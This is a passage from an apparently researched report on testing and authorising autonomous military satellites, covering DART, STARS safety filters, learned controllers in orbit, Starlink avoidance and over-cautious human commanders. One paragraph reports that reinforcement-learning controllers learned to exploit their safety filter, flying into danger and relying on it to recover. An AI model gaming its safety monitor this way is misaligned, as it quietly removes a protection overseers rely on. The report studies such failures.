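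*Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply to Parnas, argued that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That may be true, and verification tools have improved a great deal since. But a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, not that the specification correctly describes a decoy the enemy hasn't built yet.

Most of Parnas's objections apply to Golden Dome, at least for a large attack. Much faster computers have weakened his point about unpredictable workloads, but testers still can't stage such an attack, and the boost phase leaves even less time for repairs than he assumed. Golden Dome's planners also seem to be moving away from the Eastport panel's advice, because the mix of sensors and weapons they want requires a lot of coordination.

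His argument is much weaker against letting a satellite dodge on its own. The program can be small, a friendly spacecraft can play the attacker in orbit, and engineers can correct the software between encounters. For a jammer, the argument's strength is somewhere in between, because testers can measure what the jammer does to a receiver but not how a foreign government will interpret it.

### DART and Orbital Express

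Two American missions show how much can depend on how engineers move from simulation to orbit. NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, in April 2005 (a later asteroid mission had the same acronym). The spacecraft was supposed to find an old communications satellite called MUBLCOM, manoeuvre around it for some hours and leave, entirely under the control of its own program. It could not receive commands from the ground.

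DART got close to its target, MUBLCOM, but then used fuel much faster than planned. About 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, it bumped into MUBLCOM. A few minutes later, it calculated that it was nearly out of fuel and began to leave. Both spacecraft survived. Controllers had noticed navigation problems well before the collision but could not intervene.

NASA's mishap investigators traced much of the trouble to the satellite navigation receiver, which measured velocity with an error of about 0.6 metres per second. The on-board software's estimate repeatedly disagreed with its measurements, so the software restarted the estimate from the faulty data and fired the thrusters to correct errors that weren't there. The team had known about the receiver's fault but had not installed the fix. The simulations before launch assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly, so running more of them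 would have made the team more confident without revealing the problem.

DART had software to prevent a collision, but it relied on the same navigation data. When the spacecraft hit MUBLCOM, the software calculated that DART was more than 100 metres from it and moving away. A commander who asks whether a satellite has an independent safety monitor should therefore also ask where the monitor gets its data.

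DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, introduced autonomy cautiously in its Orbital Express mission. In March 2007 the mission launched a servicing satellite, ASTRO, attached to a client satellite, NEXTSat. In early exercises, ASTRO stopped at set points and waited for controllers to authorise the next step. As results came in, controllers removed these approvals in stages, until ASTRO could carry out whole sequences by itself. It transferred fuel and replacement parts, separated from NEXTSat, flew back and captured it.

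The mission also had a serious failure in May 2007, when a fault in ASTRO's sensor computer interrupted its return during a separation and the two satellites drifted kilometres apart. Controllers spent about a week bringing them back together. Later exercises succeeded, some from greater distances. The outcome was better than DART's partly because controllers could take over when the computer failed.

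Two missions support only limited conclusions. Orbital Express cost well over twice as much as DART, and its team could learn from DART's accident. Both target satellites were cooperative, and NEXTSat was built to be captured. Neither mission tested whether a machine can recognise an attack, let alone resist deception.

Still, removing approvals in stages is a good method, and it resembles the handbook's advice to borrow from the way instructors train pilots. While the machine still needs approval for each step, the controller can record whether each proposal was right. If 299 proposals in similar conditions are all correct, she can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong, before the machine has ever acted without permission. But the count is worthless if automation bias has led her to accept proposals without checking them properly, so the testers should include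 some bad proposals to see whether she catches them.

### Too few testers

The Space Force says it doesn't have enough people for this kind of testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Wants More Testers, Looking at Own Test Center* reports that Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, the deputy chief of space operations, said in April 2026 that the service needs more manpower for its new way of testing, in which buyers, testers and operators work together from the start of a programme. The operators who help with tests are also running today's satellites or learning to run new ones. Schiess gave no figure for the shortage. In February, the service's most senior enlisted member had told Congress that the whole force of about 10,000 needs to double, though for many reasons besides testing.

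The Air Force's test organisations oversee Space Force testing, and the Space Force is considering a test centre of its own. The centre might produce more specialists in orbital systems, but not quickly, and in the meantime it could compete with the programmes for existing specialists.

Schiess wants test plans that reflect how much risk each mission can bear, since not every system needs the rigour of nuclear command and control. This fits the statistics, because a few hundred harmless approaches might be enough to justify letting a satellite dodge, and a small staff could manage that. He also wants operators to get early versions sooner, even if those versions may not pass every test. That is sensible for equipment that people control, such as the Space Force's ground-based jammers, but not for a weapon that fires by itself. The service could still deliver an unfinished version of such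 a weapon in shadow mode or with a human in the loop, so that operators learn to use it while testers collect evidence.

Jeff Hanke, who runs the space business of the contractor L3Harris, complained at the same event that it is easy to be conservative and ask for another six-month test. His company sells the equipment, but delay does leave satellites undefended for longer. Automating the repeatable tests is probably the best way to save time. The Department of Defense directive already calls for automated tools where feasible, and requires testers to check after each software change that critical safety features still work. If engineers update a satellite every month, people can't repeat thousands of trials by hand each time, but a computer can repeat the simulated ones overnight.

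The Pentagon needs experienced staff to decide what to test and to notice when a simulated receiver is too perfect, because automation can't do either. Such staff are scarce outside the Space Force too. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 review by GAO, which surveyed the officials in charge of ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, out of more than 300 projects, and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. But the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

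The answers about monitoring are the most worrying. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, the directive requires a monitoring regime before deployment to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use. Test results apply only to the conditions tested. If a neighbour launches a new kind of inspection satellite, the false-alarm rate measured last year may no longer be accurate, and someone has to keep monitoring the system to find out.

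Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worries that the rewrite ordered in June of the directive could make matters worse. He asked the defence secretary what would protect American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The Pentagon could shorten the schedule without weakening the evidence if it hired more testers and ran more trials at once. With its present staff, it would most likely save time by running fewer trials, and trials in orbit are the slowest and most expensive.

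## Safety limits on board and trials in orbit

A program that has passed every test may still propose a dangerous command in a situation its testers never tried. The monitor used in run time assurance can catch some of these commands in flight. It keeps the spacecraft within limits that engineers have written down, so it protects only against dangers they could describe.

### From a proposed command to a safe one

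Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, explain how such a monitor works. The main controller proposes a command, such as a short burn towards another satellite. The monitor uses the spacecraft's position, speed and condition to predict what the command would do. If the predicted result is safe, a filter passes the command unchanged; otherwise, it alters or replaces the command before it reaches the thrusters. The cycle repeats several times a second.

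The filter works the same way whether the proposals come from a neural network, ordinary flight software or a person. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested one by having a person steer a platform with a joystick. A green laser on the platform showed where an imaginary sensor was pointing, and a ring marked an area the laser had to avoid, much as a real sensor must avoid pointing at the Sun. The filter kept the laser out of the ring.

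Spacecraft already use a crude version of this idea, called safe mode. After a fault, the satellite turns its solar panels to the Sun and tries to contact the ground. This protects the satellite but interrupts its work, which is what an attacker would want. Newer filters are designed to keep the satellite both safe and working.

Safety filters have two common designs. A *switching* filter either passes the proposed command or hands control to a simple backup program that engineers have verified. An *optimisation* filter searches for the safe command closest to the one proposed.

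To build an optimisation filter, engineers write each limit as a margin *h*, which is positive inside the limit, zero at its edge and negative once the spacecraft has broken it. The *safe set* contains every state of the spacecraft in which no margin is negative. Given a proposed command *u*ₚ, the filter chooses the command *u* that

- minimises ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖², the squared difference from the proposal,
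- while keeping d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*) for every limit.

The filter considers only commands that the thrusters can carry out. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows as the margin grows, so a spacecraft may reduce a large margin quickly, but must reduce it more slowly as it shrinks, and may not reduce it at all once it reaches zero. If the proposed command already satisfies these conditions, the filter does not change it.

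A spacecraft that starts in the safe set will stay there if a safe command always exists and the engineers' model of its motion is right.

### A worked limit

Suppose an inspection craft flies straight towards another satellite at 2 metres per second. Its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second, and it must stay at least 100 metres away. If we ignore orbital dynamics and assume that the other satellite doesn't move, the craft needs 200 seconds to stop and travels 200 metres in that time (*v*²/2*a* = 2² / 0.02). It must therefore start braking at full strength when it is at least 300 metres from the satellite.

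A monitor that checked only whether the craft was more than 100 metres away would be useless. At 150 metres, the craft would not yet have broken the rule but could no longer avoid breaking it. The margin has to include the stopping distance:

*h* = *d* − 100 − *v*²/2*a*

where *d* is the distance to the satellite, *v* the closing speed and *a* the braking strength.

Now suppose the craft is 310 metres away and its controller's next command is to coast for ten seconds. The margin is 10 metres, and coasting would carry the craft 20 metres, leaving a margin of minus 10. A switching filter would hand over to its backup program, which might brake at full strength until the craft stopped, about 110 metres from the satellite. An optimisation filter that checked the margin every ten seconds would order braking at about half strength, the gentlest command that would keep the margin from falling below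 zero. If the controller's next command was still to coast, the filter would have to order full braking.

The 300-metre limit depends on accurate figures for thrust and speed. If the thrusters are 10 percent weaker than expected, the craft needs 222 metres to stop, which leaves it 78 metres from the satellite. A speed error can be more dangerous. If the craft's receiver reads 0.6 metres per second too low, as the one on the DART spacecraft could, the craft is closing at 2.6 metres per second when it appears to be closing at 2. It then needs 338 metres to stop, and if it starts braking at 300 metres, it will hit the satellite at almost 0.9 metres per second.

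Orbital dynamics also matter more in lower orbits. In geosynchronous orbit, they would at first push this craft sideways with about 3 percent of the force of its brakes. At an altitude of 500 km, the push would be nearly half as strong as the brakes, so a real filter would have to account for it.

### The STARS programme

Hobbs and Phillips's paper describes STARS, a three-year programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Its researchers trained neural networks to steer satellites that inspect or service other satellites, and built filters to limit what the networks could do. AFRL's fact sheet *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft (STARS)* gives the reason for the filters: "AI is brittle." One mistake could cost billions of dollars, or lead to the deaths of soldiers who depend on satellite images and communications.

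The networks learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries many actions in a simulation and gradually adopts those that earn the most reward. Such a network can do its task well and still be unsafe. In one simulation, three satellites flew between 20 inspection points, and a collision was practically certain when two points were much less than 250 metres apart and the satellites' paths were likely to cross.

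The STARS filters were designed for up to 14 limits at once. Some require a satellite to keep its distance from others, slow down as it gets closer, and choose paths that would not lead to a collision even if its thrusters failed. Others require it to keep its battery charged, its parts at a tolerable temperature and its sensors pointed away from the Sun. A limit on total fuel use did not fit the optimisation filter, so the researchers used a switching filter for it.

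With so many limits, there may be no command that satisfies all of them. A warning satellite escaping from a weapon might have to exceed its fuel limit or turn its telescope past the Sun. The prototype control screen therefore lets an operator rank the limits, change their values and switch some off. But test results for a satellite with all its limits on may not apply once one is switched off. Such a change should require authorisation, and the satellite's decision log should record it. The researchers have not yet tested whether the screen helps operators understand what the filter is doing.

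An opponent could exploit the safety limits too. If a satellite's filter never lets its camera face the Sun, an attacker can approach from that direction. If the filter always makes the satellite back away from a close neighbour, the neighbour can steer it by moving closer. Work under STARS has included a learning method by which one agent herds an evasive one towards a chosen place.

Computing power was not a serious obstacle. The networks and most versions of the filter took well under two milliseconds to run on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors in the slowest case observed, and the satellites would need a new command no more often than every 100 milliseconds. Radiation-hardened processors last longer in orbit, but they are often a decade or more behind those on the ground, so they would probably be slower.

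The researchers also tested the software on drones that imitated the motion of satellites in orbit on a smaller scale. They first gave the network and filter simulated data, and then real measurements from the drones, so that errors in flight affected the next command. The drones stayed on task and within their limits. According to *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), the network went from simulation to drones without any changes, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of the simulator. But the laboratory used a motion capture system to track the drones, while a satellite would have to locate an uncooperative spacecraft nearby with its own sensors.

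Networks trained with the filter on learned to fly into risky situations and rely on the filter to get them out, unless the researchers deducted some reward each time it intervened. A satellite with such a controller has in effect lost a layer of protection. Testers should therefore count how often the filter intervenes, and also run the controller in simulation with the filter off.

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Control of Satellites* (Bajenaru et al., 2023) compared a learned policy for satellites photographing the Earth with one that followed hand-written rules. According to *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025), the learned policy never activated the safety filter, while the rule-based policy had an activation rate of 6.85 percent. The learned policy also photographed slightly more targets, 34.09 against 33.77.

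The comparison shows that a learned controller can stay within its limits without losing performance. However, it was done entirely in simulation, the satellites had no opponent, and the rule-based policy may have had poor rules. A run without failures also doesn't make the filter unnecessary, because it only puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

Instead of filtering a network, it may be possible to prove that it is safe. STARS researchers and colleagues at Stanford did this for a network that docked one satellite with another in two dimensions, proving that it would always dock eventually from anywhere in a bounded region, and never at a dangerous speed. Hobbs and colleagues call this state of the art but note that the method works only for networks with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion. For anything more complicated, a filter is more practical at present.

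### Learned controllers in orbit

Whitney and Melville trained a network to choose among three actions for a small satellite called LIME: drifting, charging the battery, and slowing the reaction wheels that turn the satellite. As a precaution, they then ran the network in shadow mode, in orbit and on live data.

Fortunately, the network had no control of the satellite. After launch, the researchers found that some of the satellite's data were in the wrong columns, so the network received wheel speeds in place of other quantities. Some units also differed between the satellite and the simulation. To save bandwidth, the team had stopped sending down most of the surrounding data, so it was hard to match the network's choices to the situations that prompted them. In tests with simulated inputs, the network's choices at first looked random, even in clear-cut cases. After the researchers trained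 it in a harder simulation, it chose to drift regardless of the inputs.

Shadow mode exposed some of these ordinary mistakes without risk to the satellite. A spacecraft allowed to dodge could similarly misread metres as kilometres, and a safety filter using the same mislabelled data would not detect the error.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Würzburg in Germany let a neural network control the orientation of InnoCube, a very small satellite in low orbit. They trained the network in a simulator and then sent it to the satellite. On 30 October they set a target orientation, and the network used the reaction wheels to turn the satellite to it. It did so again on several later passes. Space.com's *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself* calls this the first time an autonomous AI had controlled a satellite's orientation. That claim is probably too broad, since NASA's Deep Space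 One, launched in 1998, carried a planning program that controlled the spacecraft without human supervision for a total of 24 hours. InnoCube's controller was different because it had learned to turn the satellite by trial and error.

In July 2026, AFRL (2026) announced a similar flight. Staff uploaded a neural network to a small satellite, and within one orbit it steered the satellite's orientation towards its objective while avoiding hazardous conditions, without human intervention. The laboratory called the basic capability "proven", which is fair if it means that such control is possible, but one orbit is very little evidence of how often it would fail.

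The satellite also carried two kinds of safety monitor. A "watchdog" looked for situations the network hadn't been verified for, so that a backup could take over. "Guardrails", AFRL's run time assurance, checked the satellite's state and the network's commands against set limits. Both ran in shadow mode, so the flight didn't test whether they could protect a satellite from a bad command.

The monitors' records may still be useful. If a monitor would have blocked commands that turned out to be harmless, engineers can see that its limits are too tight. But the records become harder to interpret after the first command that a monitor would have blocked, because in shadow mode the satellite carries out that command anyway and continues from a position it would not have reached with the monitor in control.

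Engineers could safely test a real intervention by the guardrails by marking an imaginary forbidden zone in an empty part of the sky and ordering the satellite to point its camera there. If the guardrails failed, the camera would point at empty sky. The team could then repeat the test with a frozen controller or a sensor giving false readings before relying on the same software to avoid the Sun or another spacecraft.

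The third trial involved planning as well as pointing. Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, announced in August that its Hivemind software had run on a NOVI Space satellite. The satellite led a group of six, but the other five were simulated. Hivemind had to balance requests for images against the satellites' health, battery charge and pointing. In 24 hours, the real satellite carried out 189 commands generated by Hivemind, about one every eight minutes. SAFE, a Sedaro program that predicts the effect of a command, had approved each one.

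The companies did not announce how many commands SAFE rejected, which makes the 189 approvals hard to judge. If SAFE rejected none, Hivemind may have made no mistakes, or SAFE may have missed some. It is also unclear from the announcement whether a person checked each decision, though Sedaro's chief executive said the software let operators validate decisions before they took effect.

The software in the trials handled only routine control, such as turning satellites, managing batteries and scheduling pictures. No trial required it to decide whether an approaching object was hostile or whether to use force. The trials are encouraging evidence that a learned program can run on a satellite, which a commander would need to know before letting one plan an escape burn, but they provide almost no evidence about jamming or shooting.

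### Starlink's automatic manoeuvres

Starlink, SpaceX's network of more than 10,000 communications satellites, provides much more experience of moving without human approval. Its automatic system starts a manoeuvre when the estimated probability of a collision rises above 3 in 10 million. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day.

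Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, give the earlier totals from SpaceX's reports:

| Six months to the end of | Avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The number has risen partly because more satellites have to avoid each other. But it reflects SpaceX's caution as well as the danger. The company moves satellites that would pass closer than its own distance rules allow, and it also dodges when the probability of a collision reaches 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times as strict as the usual 1 in 10,000. Under the earlier rule for choosing a threshold, SpaceX's choice makes sense if a collision is at least 3.3 million times as bad as a needless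 dodge. The usual threshold implies a ratio of about 10,000.

Nearly all of Starlink's dodges must therefore be unnecessary in hindsight. Tommaso Sgobba, who heads an international association for space safety, told Pultarova that satellites are often "dodging ghosts" because nobody can predict air drag accurately. SpaceX accepts these unnecessary maneuvers, but a warning satellite with little fuel and an important view of the Earth would have to be far less cautious.

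Starlink's software can dodge another satellite based on where it is going, without assessing its owner or purpose. In those six months, Starlink satellites moved 1,057 times to avoid Yaogan-36 04C, which SpaceX lists as belonging to the People's Republic of China. The best argument for letting a military satellite dodge automatically is that a collision is worth avoiding whether or not anyone intends it.

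It can be hard to know where another satellite is going. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches over six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Only about half the operators of the 650 or so other manoeuvring satellites shared their flight paths. SpaceX has complained to the regulator that some of the data it receives are physically implausible, such as a path that would take a satellite in a stable orbit back into the atmosphere. Chinese and Russian operators, whose flight paths would be the most useful to an American military satellite, often share nothing.

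SpaceX has a sensible way to keep two satellites from colliding when both try to avoid each other. When another operator's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits, the two operators usually agree that the other satellite will move if there is still plenty of time, and that the Starlink satellite will move if the danger remains shortly before the closest approach. Each operator can then act without consulting the other every time. Rival armed forces could adopt the same rule for accidental encounters without trusting each other much, but it would not prevent a deliberate collision.

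Even a very good automatic system leaves some risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre reduces the chance of collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a total of a million manoeuvres by June 2027. If each manoeuvre left exactly that risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision over the million would be about 63 percent. The one-in-a-million figure is rough, but a failure rate that seems negligible for one satellite may not be negligible for a large armed constellation.

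Other operators are more reluctant to let a satellite move automatically when the collision probability crosses a threshold. At the European Space Agency, several teams work on a plan when the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026). For autonomous satellites, the agency proposes separating the danger assessment, the choice of response, and the authority to carry it out. Operators could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, while large orbit changes would need stricter conditions.

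Using one program to calculate the probability of a collision and another to check the commander's conditions would suit military satellites. The same probability might justify a dodge when the data are an hour old and fuel is plentiful, but not when the data are two days old or the new path passes close to a crewed spacecraft. Engineers could also test each program separately.

### Why a distance is easier to guarantee than a motive

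A filter can guarantee a limit if engineers can define that limit using quantities the satellite measures and can predict how each command will affect them. This works for distance and speed because spacecraft motion follows well-known physics. Engineers can't define a limit on hostile intent this way, because an inspector satellite and a weapon can produce the same measurements.

Uncertainty about distance is also much easier to handle. If tracking data may be wrong by 750 metres, engineers can add 750 metres to the keep-out distance, and the satellite loses only some freedom of movement. They can also allow for another satellite's manoeuvres if they know how strong its thrusters are, without knowing what its owner is planning. Suppose the satellite in the worked example can accelerate towards the inspection craft by up to 0.005 metres per second every second. This effectively halves the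 craft's braking strength, so it needs 400 metres to stop and must start braking at 500 metres.

This guarantee fails if the other satellite can accelerate as hard as the craft can brake, because no distance is then large enough. A filter can keep a satellite from accidentally hitting its neighbours, but it can't ensure that the satellite escapes a faster weapon.

A satellite can't simply assume the worst about another spacecraft's intent, because it would then have to treat every spacecraft that approaches as an attacker. Its software has to estimate the probability of hostile intent instead, which leads to false alarms and missed attacks. No filter on the satellite's own movements can remove these errors.

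Engineers can still put useful limits on a weapon. A hardware lock can set a time limit, and a filter could keep a jammer's beam away from a list of civilian satellites or block jamming unless the target is within 5 km. The filter would enforce those limits no matter how wrong the main program was about the situation. But if a harmless inspection satellite came within 5 km and the program misidentified it as an attacker, the filter would allow the jamming because the command would break none of its limits.

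## How over-cautious leadership can undermine a working system

A satellite can pass its tests, stay within its safety limits and still be useless in an attack because its commanders won't let it act. Leaders are over-cautious when they refuse to grant that authority, or to allow the trials that would support it, although the evidence shows that delay creates more risk than it avoids.

Calling a leader over-cautious is fair only if there is already evidence that the system works. Suppose a missile warning satellite has observed hundreds of harmless approaches in shadow mode without a false alarm, and has dodged a friendly spacecraft every time one flew at it. A commander who still forbids it to dodge when its communications link is down is over-cautious, because the satellite would then do nothing. Refusing to let it shoot would not be over-cautious, because nobody has the evidence to support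 that yet. The judgment is harder when a leader correctly says there is no evidence but has also forbidden the trials that would produce it.

Leaders easily become over-cautious because they seldom see the harm it does. A needless dodge shows up in the fuel figures the same day, and somebody has to explain it. But until an attack comes, a satellite that would fail to dodge it looks the same as one that would succeed.

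### Approval that arrives too late

*How to Train your Space Tester* (Nayak, Straight and colleagues, 2022) describes how little American satellite crews may do without permission. All four authors have directed flights of experimental military spacecraft. When a satellite develops a fault, its crew may put it into a safe state, but needs approval to return it to service unless the fault is familiar and has a documented fix. The crew must refer even a brief loss of power to a colonel or someone more senior, and wait for advice from the developer.

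Requiring a crew to brief leaders and collect signatures before taking a satellite out of safe mode is defensible in peacetime, because nobody can repair the satellite if the crew guesses wrong, and a few lost hours usually matter little. In a war, an attacker who could trip one of the satellite's fault limits, perhaps with a laser, would put it out of action for as long as the briefings took. An autonomous program would not help if it needed the same signatures to bring the satellite out of safe mode.

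Nayak and colleagues want crews to be allowed to take riskier actions in an emergency and explain them afterwards. One is to swing a camera through a forbidden angle to photograph an attacker. Most satellites shut themselves down if they do this. Another is to manoeuvre without waiting for a full collision check. The first is easier to approve in advance because it mainly endangers the owner's camera, while skipping the collision check also endangers other people's satellites.

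### Overriding a correct action

Airline pilots have long received urgent instructions from TCAS, a collision avoidance system that detects another aircraft on a dangerous path and tells each crew to climb or descend. Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds* describes a study of 1,184 cases over 12 months by Eurocontrol, which oversees European airspace. Only 38 percent of the pilots followed the correct procedure. Some of the others may have tried to follow the instruction and made mistakes, so the study doesn't show that most pilots override TCAS.

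Overriding a machine can be deadly when it has coordinated its move with another machine. In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The cargo crew obeyed, but the airliner's crew kept descending, as a controller had already told them to, and the collision killed 71 people. Two satellites could collide in the same way if their operators had agreed which one would move and a supervisor then cancelled the manoeuvre.

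Colonel Owen Stephens of the Space Rapid Capabilities Office warned that alarming messages can lead operators to fight a spacecraft's automation or turn it off, according to Payload's *Fuel Constraints Impact Uptake of Autonomy In Orbit, Colonel Says*. He compared these operators to a driver whose car flashes red and brakes by itself.

A supervisor's record can make bad overrides look like good judgement. In the earlier example, where one approach in 100 was hostile, about two-thirds of the machine's alarms were false. A supervisor who cancelled every dodge would be right about twice as often as she was wrong. But if a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a needless dodge, her wrong cancellations would do nearly 50 times as much harm as her right ones prevented. Leaders who praise her for saving fuel will teach her to cancel too often.

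Removing automation isn't always over-cautious. Shannon Pallone, who runs the Space Force's purchases of battle management systems, described one case at a conference panel, transcribed in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026). Battle managers couldn't explain to their superiors why a system had recommended a course of action, so her team removed the automation, planning to restore it once they could list the factors behind each answer. Commanders are entitled to ask for reasons, and Pallone thought it easier to remove automation temporarily than to add it to a system built without it.

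### Thresholds that hide attacks

Commanders who are tired of false alarms can raise the threshold at which the software reports an attack. This always makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes the software miss more attacks.

To see how many, suppose the software scores every approach by how hostile it looks. The scores of harmless approaches form a bell curve, and those of hostile approaches form a second curve of the same width with a higher average. The machine in the earlier example detects 95 percent of attacks and flags 2 percent of harmless approaches, so the centres of its two curves must be 3.7 standard deviations apart. That distance determines the results at other thresholds. The table covers 10,000 approaches, 100 of them hostile, with the same invented losses as before: 100 for a missed attack, 1 for a needless dodge and 1,000 for a mistaken shot.

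| Harmless approaches flagged | Attacks missed | Total loss if the satellite dodges | Total loss if it shoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 700 | 198,500 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 2,700 | 12,600 |
| 0.01% | 51 | 5,100 | 6,100 |
| 0.001% | 71 | 7,100 | 7,200 |
| None (never responds) | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the satellite can only dodge, a commander who raises the threshold to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.01 percent avoids 197 needless dodges, but 46 more attacks succeed and the total loss rises sevenfold. The best threshold for dodging is slightly lower than the original and flags about 3 percent of harmless approaches.

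A false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent is too strict for dodging but almost exactly the best rate for shooting. A leader who fears a mistaken shot should therefore raise the threshold for shooting and leave the threshold for dodging unchanged. To confirm that the system had reached the stricter rate, she would also need about 30,000 harmless approaches without a false alarm.

### The evidence circle

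The most damaging kind of over-caution may be a ban on trials. A commander won't authorize a system to act without human approval until she has evidence that it is reliable. Her superiors won't risk a valuable satellite to gather evidence about a capability that nobody is allowed to use. Each refusal looks reasonable, but together they can create a deadlock that lasts indefinitely. If the commander insists on the roughly 3,000 flawless trials needed to support a 1-in-1,000 failure rate, and her superiors permit ten live trials a year, the testing will take 300 years.

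Pallone came close to describing this circle when she said the Space Force wasn't yet comfortable letting a spacecraft decide by itself to avoid a collision, partly because it hadn't used enough of the technology to work through the risks. She also gave good reasons for caution: operators can't bring a satellite back, and debris may stay in orbit for a very long time. But Starlink's long experience with automatic avoidance is a strong reason to start trials.

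Fuel is one reason for holding back. "We're scared to use our satellites," said Stephens, who explained that the Space Force saves its fuel instead of practising, whereas pilots learn which tasks to automate by flying realistic exercises.

How far fuel use justifies this fear depends on the size of the burn. A geostationary satellite typically needs speed changes totalling about 50 metres per second a year to hold its position. Suppose it practises a slow dodge, moving away at 10 centimetres per second, returning at the same speed and stopping. The burns add up to 0.4 metres per second, or about three days' worth of fuel. Ten such exercises a year would use about a month's worth, which seems worthwhile to find out whether the dodge works. A dodge at 10 metres per second would use nearly ten months' worth each time, so operators are right to practise it mostly on the ground.

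Strict operating limits also prevent crews from learning what their satellites can do. Test pilots begin with gentle flying and gradually push an aircraft harder until they find its limits. Nayak and colleagues report that military satellites get almost no such testing after launch. They compare this to testing an F-16 at 300 knots, finding that it becomes unstable at 310, and limiting it to 280 for the rest of its life. Crews therefore don't know the hardest evasive burn their satellite can make, or the worst light in which its camera still works.

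Some operators do explore these limits just before a satellite is due to burn up, when there is little left to lose. Two of the paper's authors worked on such a campaign. Two days before the satellite re-entered over the Pacific, they found that it could safely have taken 35 percent more images throughout its life, because the rules on when it could take pictures had been stricter than the sensor required.

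Over-caution also made NASA's $225 million CloudSat satellite harder to recover after a battery fault disabled it in 2011. Engineers wanted to run it only in sunlight, but they didn't know how its parts would behave on low power because nobody had tried this while the battery was healthy. They eventually got it working again.

The Air Force Research Laboratory allows more risk on its experimental satellites, and its testers have found ways to limit that risk. Before a test, they upload timed commands that will return the satellite to a known state if something goes wrong. When the satellite will be near another spacecraft, they choose a path that lets it drift away if its guidance stops. These methods would suit operational satellites too, although experimental crews have the advantage of working alongside the engineers who built the spacecraft.

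### The 2023 pause

In September 2023 the Space Force told its members to stop using ChatGPT and similar tools because it worried that they were relying on generative AI without rigorous testing or proof that it was safe. Seth Whitworth, a senior official for cyber and data, later cited fears of data leaks and "a whole lot of unknowns", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The service then used the time to learn how its staff could use chatbots. By June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory had released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for military staff to experiment with. Whitworth's team ran a contest to find uses for it and worked with the Pentagon on new guidelines. Staff mostly used these tools for office work such as performance reviews.

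On this evidence, the pause wasn't over-cautious. A leak could have done lasting harm, while the delay probably meant some extra hours of writing. The pause is also weak evidence about satellites that defend themselves, since a ban on chatbots doesn't stop anyone from testing an escape program. But it shows that leaders can halt the use of a technology while continuing the work needed to decide whether to resume it.

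### A fighter that pulls itself up

The best-documented case of a life-saving machine that people at first distrusted comes from fighter aircraft. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, compares an F-16's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react in time, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

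Crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground cause about 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. They often happen because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers had already tried six systems that only warned the pilot, and the accident rate per flying hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots got so many premature warnings that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

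Work on the automatic version had begun by the early 1980s. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, mentions "fierce resistance" from pilots. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of past crashes. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that this analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could have calculated accident rates from it. After adding the hours, he concluded that the system addressed more than three-quarters of deaths in fighters.

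By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, so a commander who demanded 3,000 flawless trials would have refused this system too. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate was below about 1 in 560 if the recoveries were independent, but only below about 3 percent if success depended mostly on conditions that varied from flight to flight.

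The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent a crash. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise put preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Crash prevention ranks lower because the system can't prevent a crash if the pilot has switched it off. A design that could prevent 98 percent of crashes but annoyed half the pilots into disabling it would do worse than one that prevented 60 percent and stayed on.

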